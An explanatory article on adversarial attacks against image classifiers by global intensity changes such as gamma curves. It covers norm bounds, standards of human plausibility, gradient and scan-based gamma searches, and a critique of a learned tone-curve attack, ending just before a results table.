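# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers by global intensity changes

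## Global intensity changes and the limits of norm bounds

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier give it a wrong label. Most research on such attacks concerns noise that the attacker adds pixel by pixel and keeps too faint for a person to notice. In an attack by global intensity change, the attacker instead applies the same function to every pixel value, as the brightness slider or "curves" tool of a photo editor does, and chooses the function so that the classifier fails while a person still sees the same dog or traffic light. Individual pixels can change by more than the mathematical limits that define most attacks and defences allow.

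A digital image is a list of numbers. Files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives a value x between 0 (black) and 1 (full intensity). A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, therefore has 3,072 numbers. A classifier takes this list, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the classifier predict the wrong label.

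That description needs a limit, since an attacker could otherwise replace the dog with a cat and claim success. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard, write the limit as a set Δ of allowed changes. A change δ counts as a successful attack on an image x with correct label y if the classifier's top label for x + δ is not y and δ belongs to Δ. The usual choice for Δ is a norm bound, a fixed ceiling on the size of δ. With the largest change to any pixel value as the measure of size, the bound reads

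‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

On the leaderboard, ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so each of the 3,072 numbers may rise or fall by up to 8 levels, independently of the others. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ε is 4/255. An attack that stays within such a limit is called norm-bounded.

Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should survive any change within the bound, which replaces the need for human judgement. A fixed threshold also makes scores comparable. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change, and the leaderboard estimates an upper bound on it by running a fixed set of four strong attacks. In the later revision of the 2020 paper, the best model scored 66.56% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98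 models in that category and reported 75.28% for the most robust, compared with 93.6% on unattacked images. These scores reflect six years of work on one kind of change and don't guarantee robustness to any other. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient".

### Forms of intensity transformation

A global intensity transformation applies the same function T to every pixel value of an image, so that x′ᵢ = T(xᵢ) for every i, or x′ = T(x) for short. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes the general idea and contrasts it with the usual additive attack. An additive attack changes the image (x₁, …, xₙ) to (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ), with a separate δ for each value, while a functional attack changes it to (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). Under a functional attack, pixels with equal values stay equal, which is why outlines and shading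 tend to survive even large changes.

The graph of T, with input intensity along the bottom and output intensity up the side, is a tone curve. If it never reverses the order of dark and light, it is a monotone curve. The common forms are these:

- Gamma, or the power law, is T(x) = x^γ with γ > 0. A gamma exponent above 1 darkens the image and one below 1 brightens it.
- Contrast and brightness together give T(x) = c·x + b, followed by clipping, which sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Adding 0.2 turns everything above 0.8 into flat white, and no later step can recover the lost detail.
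- A logarithmic curve such as T(x) = ln(1 + x)/ln 2 keeps black and white in place and lifts the tones between them, by 22 of 255 levels at most.
- Inversion, T(x) = 1 − x, produces a photographic negative. It reverses the order of dark and light, so it is not monotone, and it too has served as an attack.
- A free tone curve has no formula. An editor or an attacker fixes its height at several points and interpolates between them, or simply lists an output for each of the 256 input levels.

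On colour images the function usually acts on the red, green and blue values separately, which changes colours as well as brightness. A gamma exponent of 2 turns an orange of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.64, 0.16, 0.04). The orange becomes darker and more saturated, with the ratio of red to blue rising from 4 to 16.

Gamma has a special standing among these forms because cameras and displays already use it. A camera sensor responds roughly in proportion to the light that falls on it. Human vision does not: people notice a given difference in light much more readily between dark tones than between bright ones. An 8-bit file that stored light intensities directly would spend many of its 256 levels on highlights that nobody can tell apart and would leave too few for the shadows. Cameras therefore raise the measured intensity to a power of about 0.45 before they store it, and displays raise the stored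 value to a power of about 2.2 to get the light back. A stored value of 0.5 appears on the screen at about 22% of the light of white. (Engineers first introduced the correction for cathode-ray tubes, whose brightness followed a similar power of the input voltage, and the current sRGB standard for image files replaces the power law with a straight line close to black.)

When the two exponents do not match, the displayed picture has an extra gamma curve applied to it. Until 2009, Apple's Macintosh computers assumed a display exponent of 1.8, while most other machines used 2.2. A picture prepared on a Macintosh and shown elsewhere without correction looked darker, because its intended intensities were raised to the power 2.2/1.8, or about 1.22. Gamma errors of that size were common in photographs.

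An attacker's gamma curve acts on the stored pixel values, on top of any encoding already applied. The exponents of successive curves multiply, so an exponent of 0.5 undoes an exponent of 2, apart from rounding. With 256 levels, this rounding loses detail in the shadows, where an exponent of 2 turns the twelve darkest levels black.

### Gamma against the 8/255 bound

An exponent of 2 sends a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.25. That is a drop of about 64 of the 255 levels, eight times what the usual bound for CIFAR-10 permits. To find the largest change for an arbitrary exponent, set the derivative of x − x^γ to zero. This gives 1 − γ·x^(γ−1) = 0, and hence

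x = γ^(1/(1−γ)).

At this point x^γ equals x/γ, so the size of the change is x·|1 − 1/γ|. Some values:

| Gamma exponent | Pixel value that moves most | New value | Change (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 98 |

Brightening mirrors darkening, since x^(1/γ) is the inverse of x^γ. An exponent of 0.5 takes 0.25 up to 0.5, again 64 levels.

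Setting the largest change equal to 8/255 and solving numerically gives exponents of about 0.92 and 1.09. If a picture contains the full range of greys, any exponent outside these limits breaks the bound. If no pixel lies near the value that moves most, an exponent slightly further from 1 still fits. The ImageNet bound of 4/255 allows only exponents from 0.96 to 1.04. The old mismatch between Macintosh and other displays, with an exponent of 1.22, moved some pixels by almost 19 levels, which exceeds both bounds. Under the 8/255 bound, the brightness shift b can be at most 0.03 in either direction, and the contrast factor c must stay between 0.97 and 1.03 if the picture contains white.

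Gamma correction leaves pixels at 0 or 1 unchanged, because 0 and 1 raised to any positive power remain 0 and 1. The attack therefore cannot alter a scan that contains only pure black and pure white, although a brightness shift or an inversion would. Pixels near 0 or 1 change little. Most of the change is in the middle tones, so the effect of a given exponent on an image depends on how many of its pixels are in that range.

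A norm-bounded attacker can also make changes that a global intensity change cannot, such as lightening one pixel and darkening its identical neighbour. On CIFAR-10, this attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers but can move the image only a short distance. A gamma attacker adjusts one number, which moves the image along a single path that leaves the region allowed by the norm bound almost immediately. It is not obvious in advance that following this one path will produce a misclassified image.

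Laidlaw and Feizi proved that an additive attack and a functional attack, applied in sequence, can reach images that neither can reach alone. Their theorem considers a greyscale image, an additive attack that may change each pixel by up to ε₁, and a functional attack f(x) = c·x with c between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. The result holds if at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂. This condition is easy to meet, since with ε₁ at 8/255 and ε₂ at 0.2, one pixel above 0.16 is enough.

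They also built an attack, ReColorAdv, which applies one smooth function to the colour of every pixel and limits how much any colour can change. It cut the accuracy of a ResNet-32, a common type of neural network, on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it cut the accuracy of a second CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.6%, even though that classifier had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images to classify them correctly. The 3.6% figure does not measure the effect of ReColorAdv alone on an adversarially trained model.

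### Norms and human vision

The argument for setting the norm aside depends on the claim that people tolerate a uniform change far better than scattered changes of the same size. Evidence for this claim predates adversarial examples. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways, each with nearly the same mean squared error (between 306 and 313, or a typical change of 17 or 18 grey levels per pixel). The versions with a brightness shift and a contrast stretch look close to the original, while the four with noise, blur or heavy JPEG compression look badly damaged. SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, is 0.987 for the brightness shift, 0.928 for the contrast stretch, and between 0.576 and 0.730 for the other four.

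In another demonstration, which bears even more directly on the norm bound, they added a constant to every pixel of an image and, separately, added the same constant to the original with a random sign at each pixel. The mean squared error is 400 in both cases, so the constant is 20 levels. Every norm of this family, including the largest change to any pixel, has the same value for both pictures. Yet the picture with the uniform shift looks almost untouched (SSIM 0.982), while the one with random signs looks ruined (0.403). These norms do not depend on the signs of the changes or how they line up with the picture, which is the information that separates a tone curve from noise. The demonstrations used chosen pictures and no panel of raters, and SSIM comes from the same research group. These limitations hardly matter for a difference this plain, but the demonstrations do not show how far a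 tone curve may bend before people object.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applied this point to attacks on classifiers. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any such norm. Raising ε does not help, because the images at a given distance from the original include some that look obviously different and some that take a long time to tell apart from it. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

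By contrast, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple algorithms detect the attacked images almost perfectly. People may not notice the changes that an algorithm detects. Still, if the argument is right, the bound allows noise that a defender could easily screen out, while excluding a mild change of exposure.

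### Three standards of plausibility

An unrestricted attack has no norm limit on its pixel changes, so researchers need some other reason to believe that people still see the same thing in the image. They use at least three criteria, and an image can meet one but fail another.

The weakest standard is that a person gives the altered image the same label as before. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission and alters the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. The attacker can make obvious changes, such as odd cropping or a strange border, because viewers do not mind them as long as they can follow the fight.

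A stricter standard is that the image arouses no suspicion. This matters when someone is watching, such as guards who stand beside a face-recognition camera and look for anything unusual. The altered input has to pass for a real one, but nobody compares it with the original. Even a recognisable edit may meet this standard, because people often put filters on their photographs.

The strictest standard is that nobody can tell the altered image from an unmodified one. This is harder to meet when viewers can see the original. A photograph altered with a gamma exponent of 2 is plainly darker than its original, but among other photographs it may just look underexposed. Gilmer and colleagues call a perturbation indistinguishable when people cannot tell the altered image from the starting image, and they could not find a real system in which an attacker would need to meet that test. A later survey,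 *SoK* (2024), notes that research began with indistinguishable and content-preserving changes and has since extended to inputs that only need to look unsuspicious or to carry a certain content.

Intensity changes fall at different points on this scale. A moderate gamma curve should keep the label and is unlikely to arouse suspicion, but experiments would have to show whether viewers notice the edit. An inverted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but no one would take it for an ordinary photograph. When a paper claims that an attack is "natural" or "imperceptible", readers can ask which of these standards the evidence addresses.

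Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found the literature imprecise on this point and proposed a formal definition. Start with an image x from some source of original images, and suppose that it has exactly one correct label and that the model f gives it that label. Let x′ be the result of a transformation that is not characterised by a norm limit on pixel changes. Write P_H(y | x) for the share of human annotators who give image x the label y, and R_H(x) for the human rating of how modified x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

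1. Semantic preservation: argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x′). The label that most people choose stays the same.
2. Attack success: f(x′) ≠ argmax_y P_H(y | x′). The model's label differs from the people's.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ. The average rating of altered images differs from the average rating of originals by no more than a tolerance Δ, which the authors set at 0.2.

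Under the opening assumption, an attacker gets no credit for an image that the model had already misclassified, or for pushing the model from one defensible label to another on an ambiguous picture. The distinctive third condition compares average ratings, without side-by-side inspection, and judges images against their actual source rather than an ideal of a good photograph. ImageNet contains old, badly lit and low-resolution pictures, so an altered image that shares those flaws does not count as unnatural. This favours gamma attacks somewhat, because a darkened picture stands out less in a collection with many dim snapshots. The condition is still demanding, and none of the six attacks tested in the paper's rating experiment, three of them based on colour, met it.

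Condition 3 is stricter than many attackers need. An image that keeps its label and fools the model but looks a little processed would be good enough for the boxing pirate, yet it is not an unrestricted adversarial example under this definition. Most papers on intensity attacks use the term more loosely, for any attack without a norm limit.

### Changes that are not global

Some attacks that alter brightness or colour are not global intensity transformations because the change to a pixel depends on its position or content. The clearest example is vignetting, the darkening toward the corners that camera lenses produce. *AVA* (Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each pixel by a factor that falls with its distance R from the centre. One part of the factor is 1/(1 + (R/f)²)², where f is the focal length. This part leaves a pixel of value 0.5 unchanged at the centre but lowers an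 equal pixel at half a focal length from the centre to 0.32. A single tone curve can't do this because it maps all pixels of value 0.5 to the same output.

Tian and colleagues' results also suggest that limiting an attack to a few parameters makes it less successful. Their vignetting attack, which adjusts only four physical quantities, succeeded on between 9% and 21% of images in one test set, depending on the network. When they let part of the factor vary freely from pixel to pixel, the success rate rose to between 97% and 99%.

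Relighting is similarly local because a lamp to one side of a scene brightens surfaces according to where they are and which way they face. Selective recolouring is local too. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) distinguishes attacks such as ReColorAdv, which treat all pixels of one colour alike, from ColorFool, which chooses which regions to recolour based on the picture's content.

Other work uses a true gamma or brightness curve, but only to support an additive perturbation. Some researchers vary the brightness at random while they compute the perturbation, so that it works better against models they have no access to. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, use gamma as a trigger. They compute one additive perturbation of at most 8 levels that makes a classifier give one wrong label at exponents around 0.5, another around 1 and a third around 2. Across eight ImageNet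 classifiers, the planned label appeared in 90% to nearly 100% of cases. The bounded perturbation causes these errors. Tan and colleagues assume that the gamma change alone does little harm, and they chose their exponents to keep its effect on accuracy small. Even if average accuracy barely changes, changing the exponent alone may still alter the label of some individual pictures, which are the ones a gamma attack searches for.

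## Searching over a single gamma exponent

The simplest attack of this kind varies only a gamma exponent γ. For each image x with correct label y, the attacker searches an allowed interval, say 0.5 to 2, for a γ at which the classifier's top label for x^γ is no longer y. The attack fails on that image if no exponent in the interval works.

### The gradient with respect to γ

An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, can treat the search as an optimisation problem. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The altered pixel values are x′ᵢ = xᵢ^γ, and γ affects the loss only through them, so the chain rule gives

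dL/dγ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (dx′ᵢ/dγ).

The first factor is the ordinary pixel gradient, which white-box norm-bounded attacks use too. For the second, write x^γ as e^(γ ln x). Its derivative with respect to γ is x^γ · ln x, and therefore

dL/dγ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · xᵢ^γ · ln xᵢ.

The logarithm is negative for every value between 0 and 1. A white pixel contributes nothing to the sum because ln 1 = 0. As x approaches 0 (black), |ln x| grows without limit, but x^γ shrinks faster, so the product also goes to 0. At exactly 0 the formula gives 0 times minus infinity, so the attacker's code has to set the term to zero. The weight x^γ · |ln x| peaks at x = e^(−1/γ), where the altered value x^γ is 1/e for any γ, or about level 94 of 255.

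| Original pixel value | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weight at γ = 1 | Weight at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (one level above black) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Near-white pixels have little weight at any of these exponents. Near-black pixels also have little weight when the attacker darkens the image, but they have considerable weight when the attacker brightens it. At γ = 0.5, even the darkest level above black has a larger weight than a fairly bright intensity of 0.7.

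The formula also shows why small changes in gamma make a weak attack. A norm-bounded attacker moves each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss, so all the contributions add up, whereas a gamma attacker has to darken or brighten every pixel together, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. The slope at γ = 1 can therefore be close to zero even for a classifier with large pixel gradients, and the attacker then has to move gamma well away from 1 to change the label.

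### Scanning the interval

The gradient at γ = 1 is a poor guide to the loss at distant exponents. Suppose a classifier recognises a traffic sign at every exponent from 0.6 to 2 but fails at 0.55. If the loss rises slightly as the exponent increases from 1, which darkens the image, gradient steps move in that direction and stop at a small peak, perhaps at 1.3, where the label is still correct. If a classifier is very confident, its loss is almost flat around γ = 1, and the computed gradient may be too small to give a usable direction.

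With a single parameter, the attacker can try exponents across the whole interval. Going from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.01 gives 151 exponents, each requiring one run of the classifier. A gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass, which take roughly as much compute as three runs, so about 50 gradient steps equal the full scan in compute. The scan also needs only the predicted label, which makes it a black-box attack. Gradients become useful when there are many more parameters, since scanning a curve with ten parameters at 151 values each would need more than 10²¹ runs.

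Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, used such a scan on CIFAR-10. Their main subject is a mathematical guarantee against gamma changes, and they ran the scan to see how far their classifiers' actual robustness exceeded it. For each image, they started at γ = 1 and raised the exponent in steps of 0.01. They stopped at the first wrong label and counted the classifier as robust from 1 up to the last exponent at which its label was correct. They then did the same downward from 1. For some classifiers, they searched for the upper end in steps of 0.1 to save computation.

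Stopping the search at the first error gives the attacker the mildest edit that works. It also means that the height of the resulting accuracy curve at γ = 1.5 is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at every tested exponent from 1 to 1.5. An image misclassified at 1.2 still counts as an error at 1.5, even if the classifier labels it correctly there. The curves therefore never rise as the exponent moves away from 1, and they lie at or below ordinary accuracy at the same exponent.

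Muravev and Petiushko compared an undefended network, the same architecture trained on gamma-corrected images, and a "smoothed" classifier that takes a vote over many randomly gamma-corrected copies of each picture. They published the results as curves, with few numbers in the text. Training on gamma-corrected images alone gave almost the same actual robustness as smoothing. The smoothed classifier is guaranteed, with a small probability of error, to give the correct label on 81% of test images for all exponents between 0.154 and 2.44. The accuracy of the network trained on gamma-corrected images should therefore be around 81% or higher in the scan over that range. The exponents at the ends of the range are extreme edits, turning a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.90 and 0.18 respectively. The text gives no comparable figure for the undefended network, so readers can't tell from it how much of this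 robustness came from the training on gamma-corrected images.

According to the paper, the intervals from the scan "can be over optimistic". A scan checks separate points and assumes that the label holds between them. If the classifier fails only for gamma between 1.203 and 1.207, a scan in steps of 0.01 misses the failure and produces an interval that is too long. For an ordinary classifier, the scan can miss a wrong label but cannot find one that isn't there, so any error makes the measured robustness too high and the attack success rate too low.

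How much a scan might miss depends on its step size. Going from γ = 1 to 1.01 changes every pixel by less than one level out of 255. Going from 1 to 1.1 changes some pixels by almost 9 levels, which is more than the 8/255 bound, and the predicted label can change within that distance. A fixed step also changes the image more at low exponents. Multiplying the exponent by 1.01 each time avoids this because every step applies the same curve, with exponent 1.01, to the current image. About 140 such steps cover the range from 0.5 to 2.

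If the attacker has to deliver an ordinary 8-bit file, they can search every distinct result of the gamma change, because the file changes only at exponents where some input level rounds to a new output level. For an image that contains all 256 levels, there are about 21,700 different files between γ = 0.5 and γ = 2. Testing them all would be easy for a single image but slow for a large test set, and it would show for certain whether any exponent in the interval fools the classifier.

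### What an interval of exponents allows

A gamma attack is limited by an interval of allowed exponents instead of a norm bound. The idea is that cameras, screens and daylight already produce changes of this size. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) reasoned this way in *GRAPHITE* when they designed stickers that make a classifier misread traffic signs. To make the stickers work under varied lighting, they simulated it with random gamma exponents between 1/γ and γ, half below 1 and half above.

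Feng and colleagues designed one sticker to make a stop sign read as "turn left ahead". It worked under 80% of the simulated conditions, in 55.7% of photographs taken indoors and in 0% of those taken outdoors. When they darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, the success rate rose to 52.9%. They attribute much of the failure to the sticker's pure blue, stored as (0, 0, 255), which was also hard to print. No gamma exponent can change this blue, although sunlight and the printer evidently did. Searching over an interval of exponents therefore misses real changes of light on saturated colours, which also contribute nothing to the gradient.

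The interval also allows some edits that would be hard to defend as plausible, because it limits the exponent regardless of the picture. In a night photograph where no value exceeds 0.2, an exponent of 2 lowers every value to 0.04 or less. After rounding, the 52 levels that the photograph could use become 11, all nearly black. The same exponent spreads the values of a hazy picture from between 0.7 and 1 to between 0.49 and 1, which many people would consider an improvement. Since both edits use the same exponent, a limit on γ can't separate them, but a limit on the result would, such as a cap on the share of pixels that turn black.

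Detail can disappear from well-exposed pictures too. An exponent of 3 rounds the 32 darkest levels to black, which erases any texture in deep shadows. An exponent of 0.5 merges neighbouring levels in the highlights and raises level 1 to level 16, a jump that may show as bands or amplified noise in dark areas. An exponent of 0.5 or 2 leaves only 192 of the 256 levels distinct. If the object that decides the label is in the affected tones, a person may be unable to see it either, and it is then unfair to count the error against the classifier.

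An interval from 1/γ to γ does not treat darkening and brightening equally. In Muravev and Petiushko's example, an exponent of 10 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.001, while an exponent of 0.1 turns it into 0.933. The dark result is much nearer to black than the bright one is to white. They argue that strong darkening therefore makes different pictures more alike and harder to classify, but this depends on the tones in the picture. If the values are spread evenly from black to white, their standard deviation of 0.29 falls to 0.20 at an exponent of 10 and to 0.08 at 0.1, so brightening removes more contrast. The argument applies best to pictures with mostly middle and dark tones.

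Rounding affects whether the attack works as well as how plausible it is. Muravev and Petiushko measured the error introduced by storing an image in 8 bits between two gamma corrections that should combine into one. For a first exponent between 0.71 and 1.33, the result differed from the exact one by at most 0.22 in Euclidean distance in 90% of cases. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about one 8-bit level per value. They consider this error usually too large to ignore in a robustness guarantee. An exponent that only just changes the label in exact arithmetic may no longer do so once the image is saved. An attacker can avoid this problem by rounding the image before every query.

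### Sensitivity of recent models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly apply one fixed change to every test picture and report the average accuracy. *GC-ART* (Huang and Huang, 2026) trained a small classifier, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with random darkening down to half the original intensity. It scored 92.2% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy averaged 85.8% across five strengths of brightening and 85.9% across five strengths of darkening, which went down to a tenth of the original intensity. Reducing contrast to between 40% and 5% of the original, by pulling all values toward the mean of their colour channel, did far more harm and lowered average accuracy to 46.3%.

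The same experiments help to explain why gamma attacks work. Huang and Huang also trained networks with a fixed gamma correction of 1.5, 2.2 or 3.0 applied to every training and test image, and these networks scored between 92.2% and 92.4% on otherwise unaltered images. So a strong gamma correction need not remove the information that a network uses to tell the ten classes apart. When an attack applies the correction only at test time, much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the mismatch with the training images.

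Vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words, look much less sensitive to gamma changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions under 133 alterations, including gamma exponents of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for brightening and 1.3, 2.0 and 3.0 for darkening. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 points at exponents of 1.3 and 2.0, a gain small enough to be noise. No gamma change ranked among the five most harmful alterations of its severity for any of the nine models in the main comparison. On the second test set, MMMU-Pro, an exponent of 3.0 lowered the accuracy of one model, Molmo2-8B, by 1.9 points, or about ten questions out of 532.

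Removing the image from the MMBench questions lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on average, so these models were using the pictures. Reducing brightness to a tenth, which leaves white at level 26 of 255, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's tones more evenly, lowered it by 3.5 points.

Average accuracy understates what an attacker could gain, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. At a tenth of the brightness, between 2.5% and 6.6% of all questions went from right to wrong, depending on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 4.4% of the questions it had answered correctly, which is the attack success rate of that fixed darkening. These figures are approximate, and Saxena and colleagues also report a 4.0-point accuracy drop for the three Qwen models under the same darkening, which is more than the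 average share of answers those models lost.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) likewise describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common image corruptions, and suggests this is because such effects appear often in their huge image training sets. It mainly tests noise, blur and snow, where the models do worse, so it does not directly check that explanation for gamma. For image classifiers, *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared accuracy at seven levels of contrast loss on ImageNet and found that the ranking of models can change from one level to the next, so the best model under a mild change may not be the best under a severe one.

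A search for harmful lighting can find failures that fixed settings miss. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) optimised the placement of simulated lamps and produced pictures that vision-language models misread. They call robustness to real variations in illumination "largely unexplored". Such relighting is local, so their result does not carry over to a single gamma exponent. None of these studies searches for the worst exponent for each picture. On a vision-language model, a scan from 0.5 to 2 would take about 150 queries per question, and its success rate would be at least as high as the rate at any single exponent on the grid.

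## The structure-preserving transformation: a learned sum of power functions

In *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018) used gradients to fit a tone curve with too many parameters to scan. Their attack, SPT, adds up eleven power functions with different exponents and learns a weight for each. Unlike the gamma scan, SPT fits one universal tone curve to each target network and applies it to every picture.

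Peng and colleagues used two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, white on black, and Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, shoes and bags.

### The curve and its training

The tone curve is

g(x) = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · x^γᵢ), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The eleven exponents γᵢ are fixed at 0.04, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 5, 10 and 25. The attacker learns only the weights wᵢ, which may be positive or negative.

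The terms with the most extreme exponents are almost step functions. An exponent of 0.04 raises the darkest level above black, 1/255, to 0.80 but leaves black at 0, so this term mainly separates pure black from everything else. An exponent of 25 lowers 0.9 to 0.07 and leaves white at 1, so this term is close to 0 except for tones near white.

Peng and colleagues define a *structure pattern* as the set of all pixels in an image that have the same grey level, or {(m, n) | x(m, n) = c} for level c. Like any global intensity transformation, g keeps equal pixels equal. They add that g "typically" sends different levels to different levels. They argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape and structure, so an image that keeps its structure patterns should keep its label. They use this argument instead of a norm bound to justify the attack, and SPT does not limit how much a pixel's value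 may change.

To fit the curve, the attacker places g in front of the target network, leaves the network itself unchanged, and looks for the weights that maximise

Σₓ L(f(g(x)), y) − α Σᵢ wᵢ².

In this formula, f is the network, y is the correct label, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the network's predicted probability of y. The first sum runs over all training images. The second term penalises large weights, and Peng and colleagues set its strength α to 0 for MNIST and 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a single pass through the training data. The fitting took a few minutes. After that, the attacker can alter new images without access to the network.

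For one image, the chain rule gives the gradient for each weight:

∂L/∂wᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂x′ⱼ) · x′ⱼ(1 − x′ⱼ) · xⱼ^γᵢ,

where j runs over the pixels and x′ⱼ = g(xⱼ). A black pixel contributes nothing because 0 raised to a positive power is 0. The black background that fills most of an MNIST image therefore adds nothing directly to the gradient, although the fitted curve will change it.

### Consequences of the formula

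None of the following consequences appears in the paper, but each follows from the printed formula by arithmetic.

At x = 0 every term of the sum is 0, and sigmoid(0) = 0.5. The transformation therefore always turns pure black into mid-grey, a jump of about 128 levels, so no choice of weights can reproduce an original that contains black. A curve that preserves the order of dark and light must rise from 0.5, which compresses the image into the upper half of the tonal range.

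This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' claim that their altered digits look like the same person's writing with "different-colored pens and papers". With α at 0, the formula always gives the same grey background. The code may contain a constant term or rescale the pixels first, and either would let the background vary. The paper cites a public GitHub repository, which should settle the question.

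White becomes sigmoid(S), where S is the sum of the eleven weights. In a digit made only of pure black and pure white, the background becomes 0.5 and all strokes become sigmoid(S), so the weights affect the image only through their sum. An attacker could instead try all 256 output levels for the strokes. Real MNIST digits also have grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, which give the individual weights some influence, but Peng and colleagues note that most MNIST values are close to black or white. A pure gamma curve would hardly change such images, so most of the change on MNIST comes from the sigmoid rather than the power functions inside it.

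If the weights sum to zero, white also becomes 0.5. Take a weight of +4 on x, −4 on x^2.5, and zero on the rest:

| Original value | Sum inside the sigmoid | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.54 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 (white) | 0 | 0.50 |

With this curve, the inside of a white stroke disappears into the background, and only a lighter outline remains where the edge pixels were grey. A drawing in pure black and white turns into a blank grey rectangle. The curve keeps equal levels equal, as the definition requires, but it also makes some different levels equal, so the picture loses its structure.

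Even a curve that keeps all levels distinct can make a picture unrecognisable. The definition of a structure pattern ignores the order of the levels, so a curve that shuffled all 256 at random would satisfy it, even though smooth shading would turn into speckle. SPT's curves are smoother than that, but a sum of eleven powers can still change direction up to ten times between black and white. With a weight of +4 on x^0.04 alone, black becomes 0.50 and the next level up becomes 0.96. Two shades that looked identical end up 118 levels apart, which would turn faint noise in the shadows of a photograph into bright dots.

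The penalty does not prevent any of this. It pulls the weights towards zero, where every pixel becomes 0.5, so it moves the output towards uniform grey rather than towards the original image. Peng and colleagues say they set α to 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST to avoid low contrast, but small weights cause low contrast. Penalising the difference between g(x) and x would have served their purpose better.

The strength of the penalty is also unclear. If the squared weights add up to 100, the penalty subtracts 60 from the objective. The losses of 60,000 images are summed, so an increase of 0.001 in the average loss would offset this. If the code averages the losses instead, as is common, the same penalty would outweigh them and keep the weights very small.

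The paper also exists in two versions that place the penalty differently. One subtracts it from the loss, as in the objective above. The other adds α Σ wᵢ² inside the sigmoid, where it is the same positive number for every pixel and only brightens the image. With α at 0.6 and squared weights that sum to 5, a black pixel would become 0.95. The two versions agree for MNIST, where α is 0, so the uncertainty about where the penalty belongs affects only the Fashion-MNIST results.

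### Accuracy under attack

Peng and colleagues attacked five small networks, labeled A to E, with one to three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. Networks A and B have the same architecture but started training from different random weights. A second set of five networks had the same architectures but was adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a norm-bounded attack that repeatedly moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss and then brings the image back within the bound. The bound for this training was 0.3, or about 77 levels.

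The undefended networks classified between 98.3% and 99.0% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, and the adversarially trained ones between 96.9% and 98.2%. The table shows each network's accuracy under PGD, under an SPT curve fitted to the network itself, and under the curve fitted to the undefended network A.

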